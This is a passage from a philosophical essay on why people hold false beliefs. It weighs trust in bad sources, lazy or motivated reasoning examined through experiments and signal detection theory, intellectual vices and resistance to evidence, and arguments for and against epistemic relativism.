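Ben's defence is weaker if he could easily have found out which sources deserve his trust. Philosophers including Alvin Goldman and Elizabeth Anderson have proposed that lay people can recognise real experts by their credentials, past predictions, answers to opponents, honesty and agreement with other experts. Levy thinks ordinary people know these signs well but can't rely on them. A practised debater can appear to beat a scientist. Each side accuses the other of dishonesty and can point to a scandal. In 2009 hackers stole emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, including one that mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Three inquiries found no scientific misconduct, but sceptics replied that scientists were bound to defend each other. Even a consensus can look suspicious, because journals and universities could also produce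 one by suppressing dissent.

Levy is most persuasive when judging a source's record takes expertise, but some records are easy for anyone to judge. When American forces had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had argued for the war because of them, asked for five more months. If nobody had found any by then, he wrote, "we will have a credibility problem". Five months later, nobody had found any. Levy treats such tests as rare, but he also accepts that people respond to evidence that is near and clear, as voters do when they turn on a government in a bad economy. Whether Ben should still trust his podcast doctor therefore depends partly on what the doctor has claimed. Ben can look around him to check a prediction from last year that a tenth of vaccinated people would be dead by now, but he can't check a claim that the agency is hiding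 a rise too small for anyone to notice.

Levy's scepticism about lay judgement also applies to Ana. If ordinary people can't tell reliable experts from unreliable ones, she was no better at it than Ben. Levy accepts this, and tells his readers, whom he assumes to be well educated, that they owe their accurate beliefs largely to an upbringing and schooling that taught them whom to trust. He also admits a problem with his own position, because he urges people to defer to experts while arguing against the prevailing view in philosophy.

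Some philosophers object that this kind of trust is circular. Napolitano explains in *Echo Chambers* that, on this objection, people who deny climate change dismiss a witness as an outsider because she accepts climate change, which is the point in dispute. Defenders reply that everybody judges strangers partly by whether they get familiar questions right. If someone told Ana that the earth was flat, she would take his views on vaccines less seriously. Napolitano observes that this defence seems to require a contentious, highly subjective notion of rationality. Judging strangers this way is also only as reliable as the opinions a person starts with, which is how people in Gentzkow and colleagues' model came to overrate slanted outlets.

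A bubble might still be worth staying in if its sources were good. Jeremy Fantl and Jennifer Lackey have argued along these lines that people with true beliefs can be right to avoid misleading arguments, such as those of QAnon supporters. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (Sheeks 2022) replies that a bubble may contain only truths, but the people inside can never be justified in believing that it does, so they should try to leave. This is good advice for Ben if he notices that he and his friends all rely on the same few partisan sources. It may not help Nguyen's teenager, who already reads outsiders. For Sheeks, using a source means generally taking its claims as true until someone shows otherwise, and the teenager has learned to do the reverse with outsiders' claims.

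### Fellow partisans on questions of fact

Levy gives goodwill great weight, and people usually infer goodwill from shared values. Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, had already argued that giving extra credit to fellow partisans can be consistent with epistemic virtue, or good habits in forming beliefs. As Millar sets out her reasoning, Ben should expect someone who shares his politics to get moral questions right, as Ben sees it, and to be a good judge of which facts matter politically. Alex Worsnip objected that a person can be good at telling which claims would be important if true but bad at telling which are true. Levy has since argued that values affect how people judge many factual questions. A conservative may fairly suspect that a liberal's politics distort how the liberal weighs evidence about the climate.

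Millar grants this but still thinks the believers make a mistake. He compares Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became the public face of the American response to Covid, with the television host Tucker Carlson. A conservative may consider Fauci biased and Carlson a friend, but she knows that Fauci is trained to judge whether a vaccine is safe and that Carlson is not. Almost every medicine she takes is also evidence that medical researchers are competent. Millar thinks Carlson's goodwill can't make up for so large a difference in competence.

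Fauci was also addressing the whole country. If he had lied about the dangers of Covid, he would have misled Democrats too, and the conservative assumes he wishes them well. She could answer that he would deceive his own side for a cause, but then she needs a reason to think Carlson wouldn't. Millar concludes that such people lack discernment, because they let shared politics count for too much on that subject, but that they are not lazy or gullible.

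In one of the experiments Millar cites, party endorsements outweighed the strength of the arguments. James Druckman and colleagues gave people a strong argument on one side of a policy question and a weak argument on the other, and opinions moved towards the side with the strong argument. When the researchers added that members of Congress from the participant's own party backed the side with the weak argument and that the other party opposed it, opinions moved towards that side instead. This result is only indirect evidence of how people judge facts, because a party's position is a fair guide to whether its supporters would like a policy. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, argues against deferring to fellow partisans even on policy, but grants that citizens must defer to somebody on questions such as a vaccine mandate.

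The comparison with Carlson is less decisive when the trusted source looks like an expert. Levy mentions Judith Curry, a climate scientist with a solid publication record who casts doubt on the consensus, and says he is far from able to assess her claims. Millar answers that dissenting experts play little part in producing these beliefs. Donald Trump did not need them to persuade his supporters that the 2020 election was stolen, and people typically believe a fringe scientist because a politician or host they like has endorsed the scientist or has been saying the same things. Millar relies on a few examples and the lack of evidence to the contrary, so Levy's explanation may still be right for some believers.

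Ben's podcast doctor has a medical degree, which puts him somewhere between Carlson and Curry. Even without knowing any medicine, Ben could ask which of his sources was in a position to find out. The agency receives reports of side effects from people like Ana's friend the nurse. Unless the podcast doctor has some other way of counting deaths, his degree doesn't help him much. Suspecting the agency of lying about its figures doesn't by itself give Ben a reason to think the doctor has better ones.

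### Who is to blame

Nguyen and Levy both think someone can be at fault even if Ben reasoned well from what he had. Nguyen excuses the person who grew up in an echo chamber, but he blames people who stay in a bubble because they can't be bothered to look outside it, and in many cases those who join an echo chamber for comfort or company. He also blames anyone who builds an echo chamber on purpose. According to the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, the American radio host Limbaugh did this by attacking the mainstream media as a whole and giving his listeners reasons to distrust anyone who disagreed with him.

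Levy is equally hard on the tobacco industry, and quotes a 1969 memo with the line "Doubt is our product". Whoever wrote that was knowingly polluting the evidence. Levy thinks that reducing the pollution will almost certainly take some coercion, by governments or other institutions that can penalise people who won't cooperate. He distinguishes deliberate deceivers from people who sincerely set up rival institutions and do similar damage, but his argument seems to excuse the sincere ones. If the podcast doctor believes his own warnings, and reached them by trusting the wrong colleagues, he has the same defence as Ben. An echo chamber could then mislead thousands of people without anyone in it being to blame.

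People can also reason badly without being much to blame for the consequences. In *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, Millar (2021) argued that individuals are not significantly responsible for the harm misinformation does, and that the only effective remedies involve changing the information environment. Levy also looks for a remedy there, although he and Millar disagree about whether believers like Ben are rational. In Macquarie University's *New book upends thinking on why people have 'bad beliefs'*, Levy says that Republican politicians who told voters that vaccines work and climate change is real would achieve much more than an expert explaining the science.

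If other people's beliefs are evidence, as Levy holds, then warnings about misinformation can do harm. Harris (2024) argues in *Higher-order misinformation* that exaggerating how many people believe a false story makes it more credible, since listeners have some reason to take a widely held belief seriously. Harris also describes a rival explanation by the philosopher Dan Williams, in which people first want to believe something and then look for sources that will give them reasons. If Ben found his podcast doctor that way, he trusts the doctor because of what he already wanted to think about the agency, and reasoning carefully from the doctor's claims does little to justify his belief.

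## The view that the fault lies in the believer's reasoning

Levy's defence of people like Ben assumes that they weigh their sources with some care, which many psychologists doubt. Ben may have heard the story of the hidden deaths, found it striking and never thought about it again. Or he may have thought about it a great deal, but only to find support for what he and his friends already wanted to believe. Some philosophers would fault him even if neither was true, because he failed to take in easily available evidence.

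### Too little thought

In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) tested whether people believe false headlines because they don't stop to think. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. People who check their answer can catch the mistake with hardly any mathematics.

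In the first study, 802 Americans rated the accuracy of 15 true and 15 false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. A third of the headlines suited Democrats, a third suited Republicans, and the rest were not political. The second study had 2,644 participants and 24 political headlines. If people use their reasoning to defend their side, those who do well on the puzzles should be better at persuading themselves to believe false headlines that suit their politics.

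Pennycook and Rand found no sign of this. Clinton supporters who did better on the puzzles believed false pro-Democratic headlines less, with a correlation of −0.25 in the first study and −0.20 in the second. For Trump supporters and false pro-Republican headlines, the correlations were −0.08, which could be due to chance, and −0.14. People with higher scores were also better in general at telling true headlines from false ones, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.22 that differences in age, education or conservatism did not explain.

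These figures are modest. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation between people, and it doesn't show that thinking harder would have helped anyone. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested whether it would in *Fake News, Fast and Slow*. They made people judge each headline within a few seconds while holding a pattern in memory, then let them answer again without time pressure. The second time, people believed fewer of the false headlines, including those that suited their politics.

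Reflective people seem to have been checking headlines for plausibility. Pennycook and Rand had asked a separate group how likely each headline was to be true. People who scored well on the puzzles were more doubtful about the implausible headlines and tended to be more accepting of the plausible ones, however partisan the headline was. Checking for plausibility works well against crude inventions. One false headline said that a federal court in Pennsylvania had granted legal authority to remove Trump, and anyone who remembers that American courts can't remove a president has reason to doubt it. But plausibility depends on what a person already believes. Since Ben thinks the agency serves the companies it regulates, a second look at the story of the hidden deaths may only make him surer of it.

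The benefits of reflection extend beyond absurd stories. *Beyond “fake news”* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) added "hyperpartisan" headlines, which are slanted and misleading but not outright inventions. Among 1,973 Americans, reflective people were in most cases better at telling these from ordinary true headlines too. However, all these participants were judging headlines one after another in a survey. The QAnon followers whom Rabb defends spend hours on research, so any fault in their reasoning is not a lack of effort.

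### Thinking hard for one's own side

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argued in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that more thinking might even make matters worse. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but they may lose their friends' trust if they disagree with them. It is therefore in their interest to interpret the evidence as their group does, even though everyone suffers when all groups do so. Kahan and colleagues call this identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. They expect it only when a factual question has become a sign of group membership, which is rare. Americans don't divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

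(The argument fits Ben less neatly than it fits a climate sceptic. A mistake about a vaccine could harm him or his children, so he has more reason to want the right answer.)

People who are good with numbers have the same interest in agreeing with their friends, and they are better equipped to find supporting evidence. To see whether they use their skill in this way, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results. In one version it described a trial of a skin cream:

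| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Someone in a hurry sees that 223 is larger than 75, or larger than 107, and wrongly concludes that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream did work. Two other versions compared cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up.

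Fifty-nine percent of participants got the task wrong. When the data were about skin cream, politics made no difference and numeracy helped. Among the top tenth on a test of numeracy, 75% answered correctly. When the data were about guns, only 57% of that group did, and numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. People whose side the gun data favoured were more likely to answer correctly than people whose side the data went against, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues think numerate people accept the quick answer if they like it, but otherwise work out the percentages and discover that it is wrong.

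Replications have mostly not found the wider gap among numerate people. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that people read data in favour of their own side, but did not find that numerate people did so more. A guest post on the site of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether that study was a convincing replication. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) then tested 3,000 participants and found no general increase in this bias with numeracy.

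Kahan had also argued that replications could fail because they relied on small samples of online volunteers, who may not be typical Americans. To address this, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people from a panel drawn at random to represent the country, after confirming with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They also covered five topics instead of one. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped just as much when the answer didn't. On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, the reverse of the original pattern.

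Even the basic political gap doesn't appear in every experiment. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 Democrats and Republicans similar problems about masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and found no significant difference between the parties. Together, these experiments suggest that people lean modestly towards their own side on some subjects, but they don't support the idea that the most skilled reasoners lean furthest.

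### Separating skill from readiness to believe

A person can misjudge the news by failing to tell true stories from false ones, or by being too ready to believe one kind of story. Many studies confuse the two. Suppose a voter judges some claims that suit her politics and some that don't, and half of each kind are true. Among the claims that suit her politics, she believes 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. Among the others, she believes 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. A researcher who showed her only false claims would find that she makes twice as many mistakes about those that suit her politics, and might conclude that politics impairs her judgment. But she also recognises more of the true claims that suit her politics, so she is right 70% of the time about both kinds.

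Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, gives a separate number for each source of error. It assumes that every claim makes some impression of truth on the voter, and that she calls a claim true when its impression is stronger than a certain threshold. True claims make a stronger impression on average than false ones, but the impressions overlap, like two bell curves. Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. The threshold, or c, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks, so it is negative if she calls claims true readily and positive if she is reluctant to.

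Both can be worked out from her answers. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Then:

d′ = z(share of true claims she calls true) − z(share of false claims she calls true)

c = −½ × [z(share of true claims she calls true) + z(share of false claims she calls true)]

| | Congenial claims | Uncongenial claims |
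|---|---|---|
| True claims she calls true | 80% | 60% |
| False claims she calls true | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.29 | +0.29 |

The voter tells true from false equally well whichever side a claim favours. Her politics affects only how much it takes to convince her. If she were a careless reader, her d′ would be low for both kinds of claim, and her thresholds could still be equal. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, also distinguish a general tendency to call everything true or everything false. This voter doesn't have that tendency, since her two thresholds average zero.

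The calculation also weakens one of Pennycook and Rand's arguments. In both of their studies, people distinguished true from false headlines better when the headlines suited their politics, which Pennycook and Rand took as evidence against motivated reasoning. But a person can be better at distinguishing true from false congenial claims and still be too ready to believe them. If the voter accepted 85% of true congenial claims instead of 80%, her d′ for congenial claims would rise to 1.29, while her threshold for believing them would fall further, to −0.39.

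Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation*, measured the two separately in four experiments with 2,423 participants. People could tell true from false reasonably well, but they set a much lower threshold for accepting claims that suited their politics. The size of this bias was unrelated to that ability, and it better predicted who would believe false claims. According to a summary by PsyPost, a psychology news site, the researchers traced the bias to overconfidence and a failure to recognise the limits of one's knowledge. In a later article, *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024) added that people are much more prone to reject unwelcome truths than to accept welcome falsehoods. If Ben is typical, then, his dismissal of the agency's accurate figures is a bigger part of his problem than his belief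 in the podcast.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), which pooled the raw data of 31 American experiments. The 11,561 participants made 256,337 judgments and were right about 68% of the time. In the table below, a positive number in the last column means that people were more likely to call a headline true, whether or not it was.

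| | Telling true from false | Readiness to call headlines true |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | no clear effect | 0.10 |
| Republican, compared with Democrat | −0.42 | 0.12 |
| More analytic thinking | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | no clear effect | 0.29 |
| Headline seems familiar | no clear effect | 1.03 |

Analytic thinking is strongly associated with telling true from false, as Pennycook and Rand would expect. Congeniality changes how readily people believe a claim but has no clear effect on how well they tell true from false, as with the invented voter. Formal education makes surprisingly little difference. Sultan and colleagues also found that congeniality affected analytic thinkers slightly more than others (0.16), which gives Kahan's idea some support. They advise caution, though, because the effect is small and large replications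 have not found it. The figure for familiarity comes from only six of the experiments.

Discrimination measures success, which depends on what people have heard as well as how they think, so the scores don't rank groups by reasoning ability. Someone who reasoned perfectly from Ben's podcast would still do badly on a test about vaccines. Sultan and colleagues suggest that Republicans' lower score may reflect the news they encounter, since Republicans see more articles from unreliable sites. Attention may also affect scores. Recruits from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk scored 0.60 higher on discrimination than recruits from Lucid, a rival survey platform, which may reflect closer attention rather than better reasoning.

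An unbalanced set of test headlines can make equally skilled people score differently on discrimination. Suppose every true headline suits Democrats and every false one suits Republicans. A Democrat with the voter's habits would judge 80% of the true headlines and 20% of the false ones to be true, for a d′ of 1.68. A Republican with the same habits would judge 60% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones to be true, for a d′ of 0.51. Sultan and colleagues' model accounts for each headline's slant, but simpler studies often don't.

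More recent work outside the United States also suggests that news sources influence people's judgments. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* reports a 2022 survey of 19,037 people in 19 European and American countries, who judged whether statements about Russia's war in Ukraine were true. People who relied on newspapers were better at telling true statements from false ones, whichever side the statements favoured. Those who got their news through messaging apps were worse at it and more biased. In countries with a freer press, people were better at judging pro-Russian claims, but how readily they accepted a claim also depended more on which side it favoured, in line with their own media's account of the war.

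### Wanting to believe and having reason to expect

Someone who cared only about being right could have a low threshold for congenial claims, even though such a threshold looks like wishful thinking. By Bayes' rule, they should call a claim true when it is more likely true than false, given both the impression it makes and how likely it seemed beforehand. At the voter's threshold for congenial claims, the likelihood ratio is e raised to the power d′ × c, or about 0.72, so an impression of that strength counts slightly against the claim. She should still accept the claim if her prior odds that it was true were at least 1.38 to 1, which is a credence of 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.42 for uncongenial claims. Her entire bias would therefore be explained if she expected 58% of congenial claims and 42% of uncongenial ones to be true. Such an expectation would not be unusual, since most people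 think their own side is right somewhat more often than the other.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) raised this point against the experiments on motivated reasoning in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Political identity and prior factual beliefs are correlated. A conservative who sees figures suggesting that a gun ban cut crime may dislike the result because it embarrasses her side. She may also have read several studies pointing the other way, and therefore suspect that she has misread the table. People recheck surprising results even when they would like them to be true, as when the bathroom scales show that they have lost ten kilos since yesterday. Most of the experiments record only that people accept data that suit their politics more readily, which could be due to either political motivation or prior beliefs.

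Tappin and colleagues ran three studies in which they measured people's factual beliefs in advance and controlled for them. Political identity still had an effect, but it was no larger in more sophisticated thinkers. Sophistication did fairly consistently strengthen the effect of prior beliefs. When Stagnaro and colleagues made a similar adjustment in their national sample, people's advantage on answers that suited their politics fell only from 9 points to 8, and a match with prior beliefs added a separate 6 points.

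In *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) tested 1,000 Americans. They found no effect of the kind Kahan described when they sorted people by politics, but they did find one when they sorted them by prior opinion on the question. The effect also appeared in the skin cream problem, which is not a political issue. This suggests that numerate people defend their expectations whether or not those expectations matter to any group. However, the analysis was unplanned, and accuracy was no better than guessing. In two of the four versions of the problem, more numerate people did worse, which is hard to explain on any theory.

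Familiarity could also explain part or even all of the congeniality effect, as Sultan and colleagues concede, because people have usually seen more of the news that suits them. Trust in sources is another possible explanation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes research in which conservatives rated false claims from conservative sources as more accurate than liberals did, and the reverse held for liberal sources. Differences in how credible people found the sources helped to explain the pattern. Levy would likewise explain Ben's belief by his trust in the podcast doctor.

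Measuring prior beliefs and adjusting for them helps, but a survey can't ask about every belief that matters. Ben might have no opinion about a particular death rate and still have firm views about who compiles such figures. A better experiment would change what people want without changing their prior beliefs. Researchers could invent a chemical, randomly assign people to play its manufacturer or its victims, and give both groups the same mixed evidence about its safety. Random assignment should give the groups the same prior beliefs on average, so if the manufacturers judged the chemical safer than the victims did, their role would have to be the reason.

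Paying people for correct answers gives them a stronger motive to be accurate. Rathje and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, found that small payments reduced partisan bias in judging headlines by about 30%. This is some evidence that motives affect what people believe, although payment may also have discouraged people from giving answers they did not believe.

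The neatest design, from the economist Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2024), makes people's prior beliefs irrelevant to the question, whatever those beliefs are. Suppose Thaler asked Ben what percentage of reported side effects the agency investigates, and told him to choose a number that was as likely to be too high as too low. Ben says 30. He then gets a message that the real figure is higher. A coin toss decides whether the message comes from a source that always tells the truth or one that always says the opposite.

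Ben thinks there is an even chance that the real figure is above 30. A truthful source would tell him it is above 30 with probability 0.5. A lying source would tell him so when the real figure is below 30, which also has probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message gives him no information about whether the source is truthful. The same is true of a message that the figure is lower. If Ben thinks the source is probably lying when it makes the agency look good and probably truthful when it makes the agency look bad, his prior opinion of the agency can't explain the difference, because his guess already reflects that opinion. Thaler found that Americans favoured the messages that suited their politics, on subjects including crime, immigration, gun laws and climate change.

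The result depends on people giving guesses that really are in the middle of what they believe. If Ben privately thinks the figure is probably below 30, he has a sound reason to doubt a message that it is higher. But if the guesses are accurate in this sense, motives do seem to affect what people believe about politics. This counts against explaining all false beliefs as sound reasoning from bad sources. It doesn't show that motives explain most false beliefs. To judge whether they explain a particular believer's, such as Ben's, one would have to look at how he responds to evidence that he has no prior reason to doubt.

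### Vices and duties

Philosophers who blame the believer usually point to more than a motive. In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), Quassim Cassam defines an intellectual vice as a trait, attitude or way of thinking that regularly gets in the way of knowledge and for which people deserve blame or at least criticism. His examples include gullibility, carelessness and closed-mindedness. In an earlier essay, *Bad Thinkers* (2015), he imagines a man called Oliver, who believes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Oliver's reason is that, in his view, the impact of the planes could not have brought down the towers. Cassam thinks this reason doesn't fully explain Oliver's belief, because other people have met the same arguments and found them worthless. He thinks the arguments convinced Oliver because Oliver has a flawed intellectual character.

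Oliver's worldview could also explain his belief. If he already thinks that governments murder their own citizens, or trusts the people who run the website where he found the argument, his character need not be unusual. To tell the explanations apart, one would have to look at how he thinks about other things. A gullible man should also be easy for salesmen and email fraudsters to fool. If Ben checks his mechanic's bills line by line and reads the small print on his insurance, gullibility is a poor explanation of why he believes the podcast doctor. Cassam himself later argued, in *Misunderstanding Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021), that accusing people of intellectual vices can itself be a vice, because it gets in the way of understanding their reasons.

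Mona Simion, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, explains the fault without guessing at character or motives. Her *Resistance to Evidence* (2024) starts from the idea that our ways of forming beliefs have the function of producing knowledge. She argues that a mind that fails to take in easily available evidence is malfunctioning, just as lungs are malfunctioning, whatever the cause, if they fail to take in oxygen from the air around them. The person has then failed to believe something he ought to believe. One of her examples is a detective who finds overwhelming evidence that his friend the butler committed a murder, and can't bring himself to believe it. His fault is that he fails to conclude that the butler is guilty, even though he has made no false inference and may not have formed any belief about the butler's guilt at all.

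On Simion's view, a person's evidence includes facts he is in a position to know, even if he ignores them. Otherwise Ben could make his belief reasonable by refusing to look at anything that counted against it. One objection is that nobody could fulfil a duty to take up all this evidence, since anyone sitting in a café could learn hundreds of facts about the tiles on the floor. Simion replies that evidence is available only if a person with ordinary human abilities could take it up, and nobody can take up everything at once.

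Simion thinks a person can reject a true claim without being at fault, because the duty to believe applies only when nothing else the person is in a position to know defeats (cancels or outweighs) the evidence. A prejudice can't defeat evidence, so someone who ignores directions from a reliable stranger because she is a woman is resisting evidence, however sincerely he distrusts her. Ben, however, remembers real occasions on which officials misled the public, and facts like these can defeat evidence. Levy would give those memories great weight, while Simion would ask whether they are enough to set aside everything else Ben could easily find out.

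The agency's published records alone may not settle the matter, because Ben has to trust the agency to believe them. But he could also check death rates from life insurers, or from countries with different governments and vaccine suppliers. If these agree with the agency's records, his memories of dishonest officials at home do little to explain why. He would have to suppose that insurers and foreign governments were hiding the same deaths, and without evidence of that, he would be in much the same position as the detective.

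## The relativist view and whether it holds together

Levy would excuse Ben and Simion might blame him, but both assume there is a fact about whether his reasons are good enough. An epistemic relativist denies this and holds that Ben's reasons are good or bad only by the rules that he, or whoever is judging him, happens to accept.

Boghossian, who rejects relativism, breaks it into three theses:

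1. No absolute facts settle which beliefs a piece of information justifies.
2. When people say that evidence justifies a belief, the most they can truly mean is that it does so according to the epistemic system they accept.
3. There are many fundamentally different systems, and no fact makes one of them more correct than the rest.

Relativists model justification on motion. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and it makes no sense to ask whether she is really moving. Boghossian explains in *Epistemic Relativism* that the view needs the third thesis because, without it, someone could accept that justification depends on a system and still hold that one system is the right one.

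Ana and Ben are a poor example so far because they disagree only about the agency's record. Suppose they differ over a basic rule, one that rests on no other. Ana counts official records as evidence unless she has a particular reason to doubt them. Ben never counts what an institution publishes about its own conduct as evidence, and relies on people who say it harmed them. (Whether real opponents ever differ this deeply is a separate question.) A relativist would say that the agency's records justify rejecting the story of the hidden deaths relative to Ana's system but not Ben's, and that there is nothing further to find out about who is right about the records.

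### Disputes with no neutral standard

Part of relativism's appeal is that absolute facts about justification would be strange. If it were an absolute fact that the records justify rejecting Ben's story, that fact would bind everyone, even people who had never heard of it, and it is hard to say what could make it true.

Relativists also point to disputes in which the two sides disagree about how to settle them. In the standard example, Galileo appealed to his telescope and his opponents in the Church to Scripture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* sets out the reasoning in steps, as reconstructed by Harvey Siegel, who is not a relativist. Such a dispute has a non-relative resolution only if a neutral standard is available. Each side will reject as unfair any standard that favours the other, so none is available. The dispute therefore has no non-relative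 resolution, and relativism is true. If Ana proposes to go by official records, Ben will object that he distrusts them. If he proposes to ask families who blame the vaccine for a death, she will object that they can't know what caused it.

Sankey (2012), in *Scepticism, relativism and the argument from the criterion*, reports and accepts Siegel's answer that a standard only has to be neutral in the dispute at hand. Ana and Ben might both accept that life insurers count deaths carefully, because each death costs the insurer money. Other people might distrust insurers, but they aren't part of this dispute.

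Carter (2018), in *Archimedean Metanorms*, tries to give the relativist a better argument before rejecting it. Some neutral standards are always available, such as the rule that one may infer a claim from itself, but they are useless for settling disagreements. The relativist should therefore say that the two sides lack a standard that is both neutral and useful. Carter finds it hard to define "useful". It can't just mean that the two sides would reach agreement if they tried, since people often fail to agree for reasons that have no bearing on the nature of justification. They may be tired, distracted or sick of each other, or arguing in groups may have pushed them further apart.

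The last step also needs a further premise, because relativism would not follow simply from the lack of a standard that could resolve the dispute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, the philosopher Steven Hales defends the step by elimination. The two sides can argue until one gives in, compromise, discover that they meant different things, become sceptics, or adopt relativism, and Hales thinks relativism is the most satisfactory of these. Carter replies that a belief can end a quarrel without being true. He adds that a correct set of rules might exist even if some people could never reach it by reasoning from the rules they already have. If Ben's basic rule excludes all the evidence that might correct it, he may be stuck with it, but it could still be a bad rule.

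### Defending a basic rule

Sankey thinks relativism rests on an argument from the Pyrrhonian sceptics of ancient Greece. Suppose someone asks Ana why official records are good evidence. She can appeal to another rule, such as trusting methods that have worked before, but then she has to defend that rule, and so on without end. She can cite official records showing that official records are accurate, which is circular. Or she can refuse to give a reason. None of these justifies her rule, and Ben has the same problem with his. Sankey considers this argument more fundamental than the one about neutral standards, because any neutral standard that Ana and Ben found would need a defence too.

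The Pyrrhonians responded by suspending judgment. Sankey's relativist instead concludes that, because no rule has an ultimate justification, the only justification anyone can have comes from the rules of their own community.

Carter and the philosopher Markus Seidel doubt that the relativist can stop there. If Ana has no reason to rely on records, it is hard to see how they could give her even a relative reason to reject Ben's story. The argument then leads to scepticism, which implies that neither she nor Ben is justified in believing anything about the deaths. Carter also objects that the relativist assumes without argument that the standard answers to the Pyrrhonians fail. Some philosophers answer that certain beliefs need no further support, others that beliefs can support one another as parts of a web, and a few that an endless chain of reasons is harmless.

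Kusch (2016), in *Epistemic Relativism, Scepticism, Pluralism*, defends the relativist by reversing the Pyrrhonian argument. People clearly know many things, so the Pyrrhonians must be demanding too much of justification. If we accept that justification always involves some circularity and depends on where a person happened to grow up, we can keep our knowledge and give up only the idea of absolutely correct rules. But Kusch admits that other philosophers also demand less of justification without becoming relativists. A relativist would have to show that each of their theories fails or works only in a relativist form, so the Pyrrhonian argument by itself does little to support relativism over its rivals.

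Boghossian himself lowers the demand by saying that people are entitled to use the system they find themselves with, without first proving it correct, until they meet an alternative impressive enough to raise real doubt. The sociologist David Bloor replied that everyone else can claim the same entitlement. Circular defences are just as widely available. A separate essay, also called *Epistemic Relativism*, gives the example of someone who believes whatever a pattern in their tea leaves supports, and the leaves could happen to form a pattern that supports this very rule. The essay still concludes that scepticism about absolute facts of justification is more plausible than relativism, because such facts might exist even if nobody could know them.

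Sankey would avoid the circularity by starting from particular things we know and checking which rules tend to lead to such knowledge. Ben could test his rule on past scandals in which the truth eventually came out some other way. Kusch objects that any such test also depends on a system, since people have to decide which cases to include and whether a false alarm is worse than a missed cover-up. But Ana and Ben could agree on how often the rule is right, for example that it had caught three cover-ups and raised fifty false alarms. They might disagree only about whether catching the cover-ups was worth the false alarms, which depends on what matters to each of them.

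### Believing one's own rules

Boghossian also argues that relativism is incoherent, whatever the arguments for it. Ana's rule is that official records justify belief in what they record. This is a general claim about justification that doesn't mention any system. According to relativism, no claim of that kind is true as it stands. If Ana became a relativist, she would have to regard her rules as false, or as incomplete, like "Tom is taller than", and it is hard to see how she could go on accepting them.

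The philosopher Gideon Rosen replied that a person can accept a rule without believing that it is true, by committing to an instruction such as "If the records support a claim, believe it". Boghossian finds two problems with this. First, an instruction always requires something, but most judgments about evidence are only about what a person may believe. Given the records, Ana may conclude that the vaccine is safe, but she doesn't have to think about vaccines at all. Second, Rosen has to explain what makes an instruction a rule of evidence rather than a rule of morals or manners. He answers that Ana holds it because she thinks it leads to true beliefs, and would drop it if she found that it didn't. But then rules can be correct or incorrect, depending on whether they lead to the truth, and she can't also think that Ben's conflicting rule is just as correct as hers. Rosen would have trouble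 giving up this answer, because someone who didn't care whether a rule led to the truth would hardly be using it as a rule of evidence.

Ram Neta proposed another way out, in which each rule refers to itself: "According to this very system, official records justify belief." Ana can believe this rule without committing herself to any absolute fact, because the rule is automatically true. But Ben's rule is also automatically true if he phrases it the same way. Boghossian points out that Ana would have no reason to accept her own system and reject his.

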